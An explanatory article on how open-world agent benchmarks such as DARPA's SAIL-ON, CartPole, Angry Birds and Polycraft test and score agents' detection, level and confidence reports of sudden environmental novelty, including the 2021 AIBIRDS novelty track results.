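# Reporting novelty in open-world agent benchmarks: detection, level and confidence

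## What is an open-world benchmark, and what counts as novelty?

An open-world benchmark is a test of an artificial agent in which the environment changes part of the way through, without warning and in a way that the agent's training did not cover. The rules of a board game may shift between one game and the next, or the objects in a video game may start to fall upwards. Researchers measure how well the agent goes on doing its task. Many of them also ask it to report that something has changed, what kind of change it is and how confident it is. Much of this work grew out of SAIL-ON, a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2019 to 2023. The research field goes by the name of open-world learning, or open-world AI, and Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, describe its aim as detecting,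 characterizing and adapting to structurally unexpected changes. (Some recent writing on frontier AI uses "open-world evaluation" for long, messy real-world tasks that people assess by hand. That is a different subject.)

### Agents and the closed world

Many of the agents in these tests are trained with reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

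CartPole is the standard small example. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent keeps the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, the agent in the common version earns one point for every step. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart reaches the edge of the display, or after 500 steps.

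Some agents in this literature do not learn a policy this way but plan ahead with a model of the environment that a programmer wrote by hand. Both kinds of agent usually depend on the assumption that the designers know every relevant characteristic of the environment before they deploy the agent, which *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) calls the closed world assumption. For learned policies, *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) states it statistically, as the premise that the same random process generates the environment in training and in evaluation. The assumption is often unwritten. For example, a CartPole policy that has only balanced one pole depends on the length of that pole, even if length appears nowhere in its code.

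### What counts as novelty

DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the call for proposals that opened the programme, defined novelty as situations that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". This broad definition covers both a single freak event and a permanent change of rules.

The benchmarks use a narrower idea of novelty, most of which Langley (2019) set out in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that strays into a region with unfamiliar kelp, strong currents and distorted sonar. Its existing expertise is no longer good enough, and it has only limited experience of the new conditions. It has to work out when the environment changed and how to revise its expertise to restore its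 performance. Langley also assumes that the changes are reasonably stable, because otherwise there would be little point in learning them. Novelty in this sense is a sudden, unannounced and lasting change in the environment that the agent was not trained on.

Novelty depends on the agent's history as well as on the world. A two-metre pole is novel to an agent trained only on half-metre poles, but not to one trained on both lengths.

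Researchers disagree on whether a change must hurt an agent's performance to count as a novelty. Langley states the problem in terms of changes that degrade performance, as do Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) in *Introduction to open-world AI*. But Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, allow for "bonus" novelties, after which the best agents can score higher than a competent agent scored before. Balloch and colleagues have a similar category, the shortcut, such as a locked door that no longer needs a key. The broader definition seems better for a test that asks agents to report novelty, because an agent that keeps fetching the key has missed a real change in the world, even though its score hasn't changed.

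Several older research problems resemble this one, and anomaly detection is the closest in name. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains the terms using pictures of cats, where a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed is an outlier, and a newly created breed is a novelty, which requires updating the model to the "new normal". The review then drops the distinction, on the ground that the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same. The distinction matters for an acting agent because the right responses differ. The agent doesn't need to change its policy after one stray knock against the pole, but it may need a new policy if the pole is permanently longer. A single bad episode could come from either, so the agent has to decide how many bad episodes to wait for before changing its policy.

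Concept drift is change over time in the data that a predictive model receives. It is often gradual, but it doesn't have to be. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists sudden, gradual, incremental and recurrent types, and gives the shift in consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of the sudden type. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) adds that one-off deviations do not count as drift. Sudden drift therefore has the same time profile as a novelty. But the settings differ, because research on drift mostly concerns classifiers that label a stream of incoming data, whereas an open-world agent usually acts, and its actions partly determine what it observes next.

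Change-point detection is the statistical task of finding where the distribution of an ordered series of measurements changed. One classic tool, the CUSUM chart, keeps a running sum of deviations from the expected average and raises an alarm when the sum grows too large. An open-world benchmark includes this task, but the agent must also keep playing while it gathers evidence and then respond to the change. Pinto and colleagues note that data streams in change detection generally contain several gradual changes, while an open-world test uses many separate runs with one abrupt change in each.

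Transfer learning and continual learning are related to open-world learning but lack its element of surprise. In transfer learning, someone tells the system that its task has changed. In continual learning, the boundaries between tasks are mostly known, and the system must stay good at old tasks, which an open-world agent doesn't have to do.

### One trial, step by step

The unit of testing is the trial, which is an ordered series of instances. An instance is one game, episode or problem that the agent attempts. Washington State University built one such test, CartPole, for SAIL-ON and published its settings in *CartPole Domain*.

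Before trials start, the agent trains on normal episodes. In the first phase of the programme, the normal pole had a length of 0.5, and the agent could push left, push right or do nothing. An episode lasts at most 200 ticks of 0.02 seconds, or four seconds of game time. The score is the share of those 200 ticks for which the pole stays up. When training ends, the agent's developers save its state.

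The trial begins with more normal episodes. The agent attempts each one once, in the given order, without knowing how many there will be. At the change point, which is the first novel instance, the pole's length jumps to 2 in the easy version of the test, 4 in the medium version and 7 in the hard one. The agent is not told about the change, and its sensor readings don't include the pole's length. They give the pole's orientation and how fast it is turning, along with the cart's position and speed. The agent can therefore notice the change only because the pole moves differently. A longer pole generally tips more slowly and responds more sluggishly to a push, so a policy tuned to the short one is liable to mistime its corrections.

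Every later episode in the trial has the long pole. By default, the test software from WSU (Washington State University) makes the switch after 30 per cent of the episodes, according to its setup notes, so a trial of 100 would have 30 normal episodes followed by 70 novel ones. Experimenters can move the switch, and Holder and colleagues describe many repetitions with it in different places. In the protocol of Pinto and colleagues, the evaluators record after each instance how well the agent did and what probability it gives to the environment having changed.

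When the trial ends, the agent returns to its saved state, so it can learn freely within a trial but keeps nothing for the next one. Without this reset, an agent starting its second trial with a long pole would already have encountered long poles, and the change would no longer be novel in the sense defined above. The reset lets evaluators repeat the same novelty many times and average the results.

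Pinto and colleagues assume agents are told that the change happens only once per trial and that it persists, so once an agent is confident that a change has occurred, it has no reason to look for a return to normal.

Piotrowski and colleagues ran a small experiment of this type on standard CartPole. From episode 7 on, they changed the pole length to 1.1 and also changed either gravity or the mass of the cart, without telling the agent that anything would change, when, or how. Their agent compared the motion its model predicted with the motion it observed, inferred a novelty when the mismatch passed a threshold, and then searched for changes to the model that would explain the new observations. It returned to its best performance after about 20 episodes. Performance dropped much more sharply for the two reinforcement-learning agents used for comparison, one with a fixed policy and one that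 kept learning. These results are averages over only five trials, so the ordering of the agents is more trustworthy than the exact number of episodes.

### SAIL-ON

DARPA published its call in March 2019 and planned 42 months of work in three phases. It reasoned that military operations constantly produce unforeseen situations and that AI systems of the time handled them badly. The programme aimed to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterizing novelty, build agents that act effectively when they encounter it, and demonstrate those agents in several domains, including one relevant to defence.

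Another criticism in the call was that researchers who studied novelty tended to invent it themselves and then build the system to handle it. Holder and colleagues make the same criticism, arguing that when the same person designs and evaluates an agent, the novelty is not truly unanticipated and the results overstate what the agent can do.

To keep agent designers from seeing the test novelties, SAIL-ON had ten teams design agents and six other teams design the tests, with a firewall between them. Each agent also had to work in more than one domain, which made it harder to tune a system to the quirks of a single game. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), a paper by one of the Monopoly agent teams, describes how much the team knew. It knew the broad classes of novelty it faced, such as changed rents or rearranged properties, and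 the three grades of difficulty, but had no further details of the novelties or their distribution.

The secrecy was partial, and probably had to be. Agent teams helped to maintain the programme's shared hierarchy of novelty types, which in its final version has eight levels running from objects to events. They could also practise on sample novelties, such as a heavier cart in CartPole. Both the first and second phases used a longer CartPole pole as a novelty. In the second, the normal length was 2 and the novel lengths were 3, 5 and 8, so only the numbers were new to anyone who knew about the first phase. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding novelties also makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results.

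The domains fall into two groups. In the interactive domains, the agent acts and sees what follows. These were CartPole, Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds (a game in which the player knocks down structures by firing birds from a slingshot) and ViZDoom (a research platform based on the shooting game Doom). In the perceptual domains, such as image recognition and activity recognition in video, the agent classifies what it is shown. Holder and colleagues came to regard the two groups as fundamentally different. An agent in a game can test a suspicion, for example by trying a shot to see whether gravity has changed. An image classifier can't run such tests, so it depends on outside feedback, such as correct labels for some of the puzzling images.

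### Telling the agent, and comparing it with a baseline

A poor score after the change point has at least two possible explanations: the agent may have failed to notice the change, or it may have noticed but been unable to cope. SAIL-ON separated these by testing agents under both system detection, in which the agent has to find the change itself, and given detection, in which the evaluators tell it when the change occurs. The programme's software guide, DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*, calls these conditions "without red light" and "with red light". In the image and video tests, an agent working "with red light" receives the identifier of the first novel item. In CartPole, a marker after every sensor reading gives the current episode's status as novel, normal or unknown; under system detection it stays at unknown.

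With "given detection", an agent could be told more than when the novelty begins. The CartPole software can add hints in stages, first the level of the novelty, then the object concerned, then the property that changed, and finally the direction of the change. Two agents tested "with red light" may therefore have received very different amounts of help.

Later benchmarks kept the idea under other names. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), an Angry Birds testbed, distinguishes "informed" from "uninformed" evaluation. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents that work through a computer's command line. It compares tasks with an undisclosed change against versions whose instructions state the change but give no advice on handling it. In this design, though, the environment breaks the assumptions behind the agent's usual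 strategy from the start, rather than changing partway through a series.

The other point of comparison is the baseline agent, a competent player of the normal game with no mechanism for handling novelty. It goes through the same trials. Its drop in score gives a measure of how disruptive the change is for an ordinary good agent, without which a raw score after the change means little. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* builds the baseline into every measure of reaction performance, that is, of how well the agent does its task after the change point. Holder and colleagues give two formulas, with α for the agent under test, β for the baseline and P for average task performance:

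$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}} \qquad\qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

Suppose the baseline scores 0.9 before the pole grows and 0.2 afterwards, while the agent under test scores 0.6 afterwards. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, so the agent kept two thirds of normal performance. Performance task improvement (PTI) is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75; a score of 0.5 would mean it only matched the baseline. Published NRP figures may not be comparable, because Pinto and colleagues use the name for a different fraction, which adds the agent's later score to the denominator. The same agent would get 0.4 on their version.

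The baseline usually fails to recover. But SAIL-ON's evaluators also found agents whose performance barely dropped, because they played in a way that did not depend on what had changed. Holder and colleagues call these robust agents. Such an agent can get an excellent reaction score without detecting any novelty.

### Benchmarks that do not centre on a report

Some of these benchmarks do not measure detection. NovGrid adds novelties to MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds in which an agent moves around, picks up keys and opens doors. In its main example, the yellow key stops working and the blue one opens the door instead. Balloch and colleagues, who had DARPA funding, supply four metrics: how well performance holds up at the moment of change, how good it eventually becomes, how many steps the recovery takes, and how well the agent does after a single novel episode. All four measure adaptation,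 and metrics for detection and characterization are left to future work. Their demonstration agent, a standard reinforcement learner with no special mechanism for handling novelty, took around 300,000 steps to settle after the keys changed, far more than the "limited experience" in Langley's problem. *NovelGym* (2024) likewise proposes five metrics of task performance before and after the change.

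NovPhy measures both detection and adaptation but gives priority to adaptation. Agents in its uninformed condition must report the task at which they think the novelty appeared, but Gamage and colleagues argue that performing the task matters more to a working agent than noticing that something is new. They also designed the tasks so that the solution to the normal version changes when the novelty appears. They say this makes detection trivial, because an agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working.

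## Why ask for a report when the task score already shows how the agent copes?

A task score doesn't reliably show whether an agent noticed a change in its environment. The agent can score well without noticing the change, or notice it and still score badly. Evaluators who record only the score lose this information, even if performing the task matters most, as Gamage and colleagues hold.

### Silent failure

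Suppose an Angry Birds agent always takes the most direct open path to each pig. Partway through a trial, egg-shaped objects appear that cost the player 10,000 points when hit. The agent carries on with its old plan. It still kills pigs and clears levels, but some of its shots now hit eggs and its total falls. It raises no alarm and has no reason to try a different path. This is a silent failure: the agent continues to act after a change with degraded results and no signal that anything is wrong. (The agent is invented, but the eggs come from a real competition described below.)

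Other failures are easy to see. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* describes an agent for Polycraft, a Minecraft-like world in which the agent gathers materials to craft a pogo stick. In one novelty, the agent can no longer collect rubber from a tree tap and has to break the tap instead. The old action fails outright, and the agent usually tries its recovery strategies, runs out of them and gives up. Kejriwal and colleagues similarly contrast "overt catastrophic failures" with behaviour that ignores a changed context.

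In a benchmark, evaluators can detect a silent failure from the score because they planted the change and have a baseline agent for comparison. A user outside the test has neither advantage. A falling score might come from the eggs, harder levels or a run of bad luck. A report from the agent would help most here, so the case for reports is stronger for agents in use than for agents under test.

### Reasons for a separate report

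In *Science Birds Novelty*, Xue, Pinto and colleagues give a reason that applies within the test itself. They want a testbed to record detection and characterization alongside performance. They say they care about adaptation, but they also want to know whether an agent adapted because it detected the novelty "or just because of luck".

Goel and colleagues found an agent that coped with a novelty by luck. In their Polycraft world, a rival competes with the agent for materials, and in one novelty the rival starts going for the diamond ore first. The basic version of the agent never detected the change, but it coped fairly well because its planner happened to put diamonds early in the plan. The researchers then added a component that predicts how other characters behave. This version flagged the rival's early mining as unlikely, investigated by copying it, and so got its own diamonds in time.

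An evaluator with only the task scores would have seen almost no difference between the two versions of the agent, although one usually detected the change and the other often didn't. Across all novelties that changed another character's goals, the extra component raised the share of correctly detected trials (those with no alarm before the change and at least one after it) from 70.0 to 95.6 per cent. The agent completed its task in 81.2 per cent of episodes without the component and 82.7 per cent with it.

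A second argument is that detection can trigger relearning. *AI Autonomy* (2022), which proposes a framework for agents that learn on their own initiative, treats a detected novelty as the agent's motivation to learn. Holder and colleagues add that characterizing the novelty can help the agent choose how to adapt. But relearning requires only a signal inside the agent. In *RAPid-Learn* (2022), a framework that combines planning with reinforcement learning, a change to the rubber trees makes the agent's plan fail, and that failure is enough to make the agent learn a new way to act, whether or not it reports anything. Relearning is therefore a reason to build agents that detect novelty. It supports reporting only indirectly, because evaluators may have no other access to the signal. Goel and colleagues point out that good performance does not show whether an agent detected a novelty unless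 the agent explicitly indicates it.

A report could also alert a person, though this reason is mostly inferred from how people would use such agents. A supervisor who learns that conditions have changed could stop the agent, check its work or take over. Holder and colleagues make a similar argument when they write that understanding an AI system's decisions matters as much as accuracy in safety-critical uses, such as autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis. But they are discussing explanations, and an alarm can be useful even if it doesn't explain the agent's decisions.

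An agent might also report a change that has not yet hurt its performance. This reason is also partly an inference, but Goel and colleagues give a good example, in which an unfamiliar character, the supplier, appears in the agent's world. The supplier could be the only source of a necessary material, a convenient shortcut or completely irrelevant, and the agent can't know which until it tries some interactions. When the supplier first appears, the score may be the same in all three cases.

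An agent's reports can contain information that its scores lack. One of the Angry Birds novelties that Pinto and colleagues tested was neutral, meaning that it left the achievable score about the same. Their Agent B matched the baseline agent's normal performance after the change, so its score gave no sign of a novelty. It still reported the change correctly in 60 per cent of trials and raised no false alarms. However, it needed about 44 of the 100 novel games on average to do so, and their Agent A never detected the same change correctly.

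A report can add to the task score only if the agent bases it on something besides the score. In the NovPhy experiments, the agents that had to find the change themselves raised an alarm when their pass rate shifted, so the reports of such agents largely restate the score. Pig Shooter, which fires straight at the pigs and gets much the same result every time, had the lowest rate of correct detection. The 47 human players, who could see the objects, recognised a newly coloured pig or block in every trial, nearly always in the first level where it appeared.

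### The AIBIRDS 2021 Novelty Track

If detecting a change were the main step towards coping with it, the best detectors should also tend to score best. AIBIRDS, an annual contest for programs that play Angry Birds, provides some evidence on this. In 2021 the organisers added a novelty track, and Xue and colleagues report the design and results.

Six teams took part. The organisers prepared six novelties that the teams had not seen, two for each of three levels in the version of the SAIL-ON hierarchy then in use:

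- **Class:** an egg-shaped object that costs 10,000 points when hit, and a new bird that slides along the ground.
- **Attribute:** pigs that are red, and a red bird that leaves the slingshot with more force.
- **Representation:** a game flipped upside down, and a game with its red and blue colour channels swapped.

Each agent played ten trials for each novelty and ten more with no novelty. A trial with a novelty had between 0 and 10 normal games followed by 40 novel ones, and the teams did not know these numbers. Each agent played about 3,500 games. For every game, the agent reported a number between 0 and 1, and the organisers treated anything above 0.5 as a claim that the novel games had begun.

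The agent with the highest total score in the novel games won the competition. A game counted towards the total only if the agent killed all the pigs. A separate award went to the best detector, judged by a score that combined the share of correctly detected trials with the speed of detection.

| Agent | Correctly detected trials | Novel games needed to detect | Detection score | Task score (millions) |
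|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.23 | 24.52 | 49.7 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.13 | 24.58 | 41.2 |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.86 | 25.12 | 37.8 |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1 | 2.44 | 36.2 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.49 | 26.32 | 28.4 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1 | 1.95 | 19.5 |

CIMARRON won the competition. HYDRA flagged the most trials correctly but needed almost ten novel games to do so. OpenMIND was right less often than HYDRA but much faster, and it won the detection award although it came fifth out of six on the task.

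BamBirds outscored OpenMIND on the task while flagging only 6 per cent of trials correctly. Its detection figures, like Shiro's, look like those of an agent that reports novelty from the first game. Such an agent would be right only in the few trials that started with a novel game, and in those it would be right immediately. This is a guess, because Xue and colleagues do not explain the figures. If it is correct, these two agents were not really trying to detect novelty, and their results are weak evidence of how detection relates to performance.

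The other four agents were clearly detecting something, and their order by detection score is the reverse of their order by task score. But the four detection scores lie within two points of each other, so different results in a few trials could have changed the order.

The results for the representation novelties are harder to attribute to chance. OpenMIND scored 39.00 for detection, the maximum possible, so it must have detected every one of these changes in the first novel game. CIMARRON scored only 18.90 for detection, but its task score was 9.2 million points, more than twice OpenMIND's 3.9 million.

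Detection may still have helped OpenMIND. Raw task scores mix general skill with adaptation, and these agents probably differed a lot in skill. BamBirds had won the standard AIBIRDS track in 2019. The published totals cover only novel games and include no baseline agent, so OpenMIND may have been a weak player that handled the changes well. To find out whether detection helped, the organisers would have needed OpenMIND's score on normal games, or the score of the same agent with its detector switched off.

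### Knowing about a change without coping with it

Better-controlled tests also separate detection from performance. Pinto and colleagues ran both of their agents on a novelty that lowered the achievable score. Agent A correctly flagged it in 84 per cent of trials, after about nine novel games, but scored nothing after the change, giving it a reaction performance of zero. Agent B detected the change in every trial and did much better than the baseline. Both agents detected the change about equally quickly, so the difference in their scores must come mainly from how well they could respond to it.

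The "informed" condition in NovPhy removes the need to detect the novelty. All seven agents in this condition still scored zero when the slingshot moved to the other side of the screen, and almost zero when gravity reversed. Gamage and colleagues attribute these failures to the trajectory planner, which calculates how to shoot at a given target under normal conditions. The agents kept relying on it after the change had made its calculations wrong. Human players solved more than 90 per cent of the last levels in the same trials.

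These zeros also weaken an alternative to asking for reports, which is to compare an agent's scores when it is told about the change and when it isn't. If the agent scores higher when told, it had probably missed something. But if it scores zero both times, the comparison can't show whether it had noticed the change by itself.

Telling an agent about a change helps more when the information is specific and the agent can use it. When Singh and colleagues told their language-model agents exactly what the hidden change was before they started, the agents recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 per cent for individual models. The informed agents in NovPhy were told when the change had happened but not what it was. The two tests also differ in almost every other respect, so the content of the message may explain only part of the difference in how much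 it helped.

Even the language models often recognised a change without revising their strategy. When they were not told about the change, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80 per cent of attempts, according to a model that judged the transcripts. GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent of attempts, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1 per cent. The weaker models in the study more often retried approaches that had already failed.

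### Can detection get in the way?

An agent can get better at detecting novelty and yet complete its task less often. Goel and colleagues tested several versions of their Polycraft agent on 288 novelties, many of them hidden from the development team. The version that detected novelty best had two added components, one that predicts other characters' behaviour and one that learns new actions by reinforcement. It correctly flagged 88.7 per cent of trials but completed the task in 61.9 per cent of episodes, the lowest figure of the four versions tested on the task. The version with only the learning component correctly flagged 84.7 per cent of trials and completed the task most often, in 66.6 per cent of episodes.

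The researchers attribute the drop to an unplanned loop. When the agent explores, it changes the world, and other characters behave differently in response. The agent then detects this behaviour as novel and explores further, which leaves it less time for the task. The researchers ran each version only once, so small differences between versions may not be reliable. The loop is still plausible, and it would affect any agent that investigates every surprise.

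They also describe a tension between finding novelties and making the pogo stick. Their agent always puts the task first, so it sometimes misses a novelty. They ask whether a benchmark should reward detection as a separate goal, which the agent could weigh against the task. That seems fairer to agents that have to report, but the task score would then depend partly on how much the evaluators reward a report.

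SAIL-ON's organisers reached a similar view after three major evaluations. Holder and colleagues conclude that how well an agent reacts to novelty does not directly depend on how accurately it detects it, and that agents have to divide their resources between detecting a change and dealing with it. They found that agents can handle novelty through a mix of adaptability and resilience, which lets robust agents do well without adapting.

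Holder and colleagues' conclusion on characterization is a bigger problem for the case for reports. Agent teams developed ways to characterize novelties, but this did not significantly improve adaptation. In principle, an agent that knows gravity has changed should have less to search through than one that knows only that its shots are missing. The characterizations may have been too coarse to guide a repair, or the agents may have had no way to use them. Holder and colleagues do not say which, and they do not give the figures behind these conclusions.

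Detection may still help agents adapt. Human players in NovPhy showed a closer link between the two. In some combinations of novelty and task, players who took longer to notice the change also tended to adapt less well. One clear exception was a stronger updraught that required only a slightly different shot angle. Players adapted to it equally well whether or not they reported noticing anything.

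### Reports as a tool for oversight

One can reply to SAIL-ON's findings that a report can be valuable even if it never raises the task score. If the report is meant to let a person decide whether to trust the agent, it should be judged by how good that person's decisions are.

There is little direct evidence that an agent's reports help the people supervising it. Holder and colleagues list eight SAIL-ON measures. Three concern detection and five concern task performance, but none measures whether a report helped anyone. An experiment could test this by giving some supervisors the agent's reports and others only its scores, then comparing how soon they step in and how often they do so needlessly.

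The indirect evidence is mixed. Agent B's warnings about a neutral change show that a report can add information. But in Polycraft, the basic agent detected novelty least reliably where the score was least informative. When other characters began to act in new ways, it correctly flagged only 61.1 per cent of the trials, though it still completed its task in 94.4 per cent of episodes. It flagged 92.2 per cent when the environment changed, but a supervisor would probably have seen that problem without a report, because the agent completed only 41.1 per cent of episodes.

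False alarms are the other difficulty. Goel and colleagues found that their agent with the behaviour-predicting component raised only three false alarms in 150 normal episodes, a rate of 2 per cent. But those three fell in two of the three 50-episode runs that contained no novelty. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, an agent has about a 64 per cent chance of raising at least one in 50 normal episodes. A supervisor of many such agents would often get false alarms and might soon start to ignore alarms.

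## What does a novelty report contain?

The simplest novelty report is a single message from the agent telling the evaluators that something has changed. In other tests, the agent reports a number that it updates after every game, or a set of probabilities for different kinds of change. An agent that is 40 per cent sure of a change can express this in some tests, but in others it can only report a change or report nothing.

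Four test systems from SAIL-ON or related work cover most of the range of novelty reports. One is the Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL), a Minecraft-based platform on which agents craft pogo sticks. Goss, Steininger and colleagues (2023) document its commands in *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)*. The others are Science Birds Novelty (the Angry Birds testbed used for the 2021 competition), WSU's CartPole, and the SAIL-ON protocol for images and video.

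| Test system | When the agent reports | What it must send | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | When it chooses | The command itself | One level, a confidence value from 0 to 100, a free-text message |
| Science Birds Novelty | For every game | A probability that novelty has begun | In the general protocol, its own detection threshold |
| WSU CartPole | After every episode | Probabilities for levels 0 to 8 | The entity, the attribute and the direction of change |
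| SAIL-ON images | For every batch | A probability that the world has changed, and class probabilities for each image | Nothing further |

PAL uses event reports, which an agent sends only when it thinks it has found a novelty. The other three systems use running estimates, which an agent must keep sending even when it has noticed none.

### Event reports

An agent in PAL acts by sending text commands, one per tick of the game clock, to move, break a block or craft an item. REPORT_NOVELTY is another of these commands. PAL replies to commands but never contacts the agent first, so it never asks whether anything has changed. An agent that meets an unfamiliar block might send this invented message:

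```
REPORT_NOVELTY -l 1 -c 80 -m "unfamiliar block beside the trees"
```

The first value is the novelty level (here 1, for objects), the second is the confidence, and the third is free text. The manual prints the level flag as a capital I, but it is probably a lower-case L. All three values are optional, so the command alone is a complete report. At least one team seems to have omitted the confidence value. Tufts HRI Lab's *Class ReportNovelty*, which documents the code of a Polycraft agent, lists fields for the level and the message but none for confidence.

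Free text lets an agent describe a change that nobody foresaw. But two agents may word the same change differently, so someone has to read the messages or write a program to interpret them.

An agent gives a confidence value only when it reports a novelty, so evaluators can't tell how confident it was in games when it sent no report. It may have been almost certain that nothing had changed, or it may have been 45 per cent sure of a change and waiting for more evidence.

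Goss and colleagues don't list a command for withdrawing a report. To retract one, an agent could send a second report with a low confidence value or write "false alarm" in the message, but the manual doesn't define how evaluators should treat either.

The value of an alarm also depends on the test condition. Each reply from PAL includes a "Distribution" field. Under system detection this field contains "Uninformed", but under given detection it contains "PreNovelty" or "Novelty", which the agent could copy into its report.

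### What PAL's confidence value could mean

Goss and colleagues describe the confidence value as a "confidence interval 0f:100f" without defining it further. The letter f marks a decimal number in Java and similar languages. PAL's command appears to take a single number, so "interval" probably means only that the number must lie between 0 and 100. In statistics, a confidence interval is instead a range calculated from data, such as 60 to 80.

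That still leaves open what the agent should be confident about. There are at least three plausible readings:

- **Any change:** the probability that the environment has changed in some way, with the level as a best guess.
- **The stated level:** the probability that a change of that particular level has occurred.
- **Strength of evidence:** how unusual the agent's observations are compared with normal games.

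The same agent could send very different numbers under these readings. Suppose it starts with a 5 per cent chance that the environment has changed. It then sees something that turns up in 1 per cent of normal games and 50 per cent of novel ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a change is now

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.72$$

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 72 per cent chance that the game has changed. If confidence means the probability of any change, the agent should send 72. If confidence means the probability of a level 1 change, and the agent thinks any change has a 60 per cent chance of being at level 1, it should send 43, because 0.72 × 0.6 is about 0.43. If confidence means how unusual the observation is, the agent might send 99, because the observation is stranger than 99 per cent of what it sees in normal games.

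The first reading seems the most likely, since an agent can send a confidence value without naming a level, but a team could reasonably have chosen another. A value of 80 may therefore mean different things for two agents, and evaluators can't compare the values unless they know how each team calculated them. A one-sentence definition in the manual would have prevented most of this ambiguity.

### Running estimates and thresholds

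In Science Birds Novelty, the agent gives a number between 0 and 1 for every game. The values for six games might be:

```
0.05   0.10   0.35   0.60   0.85   0.95
```

Each number is the agent's probability that the change has happened by that point in the trial, not a rating of how odd the latest game was. The change is permanent, so an agent that is already sure it has happened should keep its estimate high even if the next game looks normal.

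This format gives evaluators information that PAL leaves out. They can see that the agent already assigned some probability to novelty in the third game, and how quickly that probability rose. They can't see what the suspected novelty was, because Xue and colleagues' protocol records only a probability and a task score for each game.

Evaluators need a detection threshold to turn the probabilities into an alarm. In Pinto and colleagues' general protocol, the agent reports its own threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent above raises its alarm in the fourth game; with 0.3 it would do so in the third, and with 0.8 in the fifth. A team can therefore make its agent more cautious about raising an alarm by raising the threshold, without changing the probabilities. The agent can also report a score that isn't a probability, as long as stronger signs of novelty produce a higher score and the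 threshold suits that score.

The 2021 competition fixed the threshold at 0.5 for everyone, which is simpler but can distort the numbers agents report. Suppose a team wants its agent to be 80 per cent sure before it raises an alarm. When the agent is 75 per cent sure, it has to report 0.5 or less, because 0.75 would count as an alarm. The team loses nothing by doing this if the evaluators use the number only to decide whether there was an alarm.

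### Withdrawing an alarm

A running estimate lets an agent withdraw an alarm by sending a lower number. If it sends 0.6 after one game and 0.2 after the next, evaluators can see the revision.

Under the usual measures, a trial with a false alarm doesn't count as correctly detected, even if the agent withdraws the alarm one game later. Pinto and colleagues treat all such false alarms as equally bad, because an agent that raises one doesn't know how many normal games are still to come. That is reasonable if someone acts on the first alarm immediately, for example by shutting the agent down, but a quick withdrawal could be quite valuable if a supervisor would wait a few games before acting.

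An agent can also withdraw a correct alarm. If its estimate crosses the threshold in the first novel game and then drops back for the rest of the trial, the trial still counts as a correct detection. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents won't do this. For those that do, they suggest counting only the trials in which the estimate stays above the threshold.

### Reporting the level and the details

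WSU's CartPole asks for the most detailed report of the four. In its later versions, the cart can also move forwards and backwards, and blocks fly around it. After an episode with a longer pole, an agent might send:

```json
"novelty_characterization": {
    "level": [
        {"level_number": 0, "probability": 0.15},
        {"level_number": 1, "probability": 0.60},
        {"level_number": 6, "probability": 0.25}
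    ],
    "entity": "pole",
    "attribute": "size",
    "change": "increase"
}
```

Level 0 means no novelty, so this agent puts the chance of a change at 85 per cent. It rates a changed object (level 1) as probable, but still gives some probability to a change that affects the whole environment, such as stronger gravity (level 6). PAL allows only one level per report, so this agent would have to report level 1 without its uncertainty about the level.

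Only the levels and their probabilities are compulsory, and the software counts any level the agent leaves out as 0.0. Agents can therefore skip unlikely levels, but they can also rule out a normal episode by mistake. If an agent sends only level 1, with a probability of 0.60, level 0 (a normal episode) counts as zero. An evaluator who calculates the probability of a change as one minus the probability of level 0 then gets 1.0, while one who adds up levels 1 to 8 gets 0.6. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 would expose the mistake, but the instructions in *CartPole Domain* only limit each probability to between 0 and 1.

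For the other three fields, the agent chooses from fixed lists. The entities include the cart, the pole, the blocks and the walls. There are twelve attributes, including size, mass, friction and bounce, and six directions of change. "Increase" and "increasing" are separate directions. In WSU's sample novelties, "increase" describes blocks that are larger than before, while "increasing" describes a world in which new blocks keep appearing. WSU uses the same fields for the hints it can give agents, so a program could compare an agent's answer word by word with the true one.

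Fixed lists can't describe every novelty. One novelty from the first phase of SAIL-ON made the sensors less precise, so each reading could take only ten, six or three different values. The lists have no word for sensors or precision. Another sample novelty changes gravity for the blocks, the cart and the pole, but a report can name only one entity, and WSU's hint for this novelty mentions only the blocks. The descriptive fields also carry no probabilities. The agent in the example can divide its belief between levels 1 and 6, but it has to name the pole as the entity without giving a probability.

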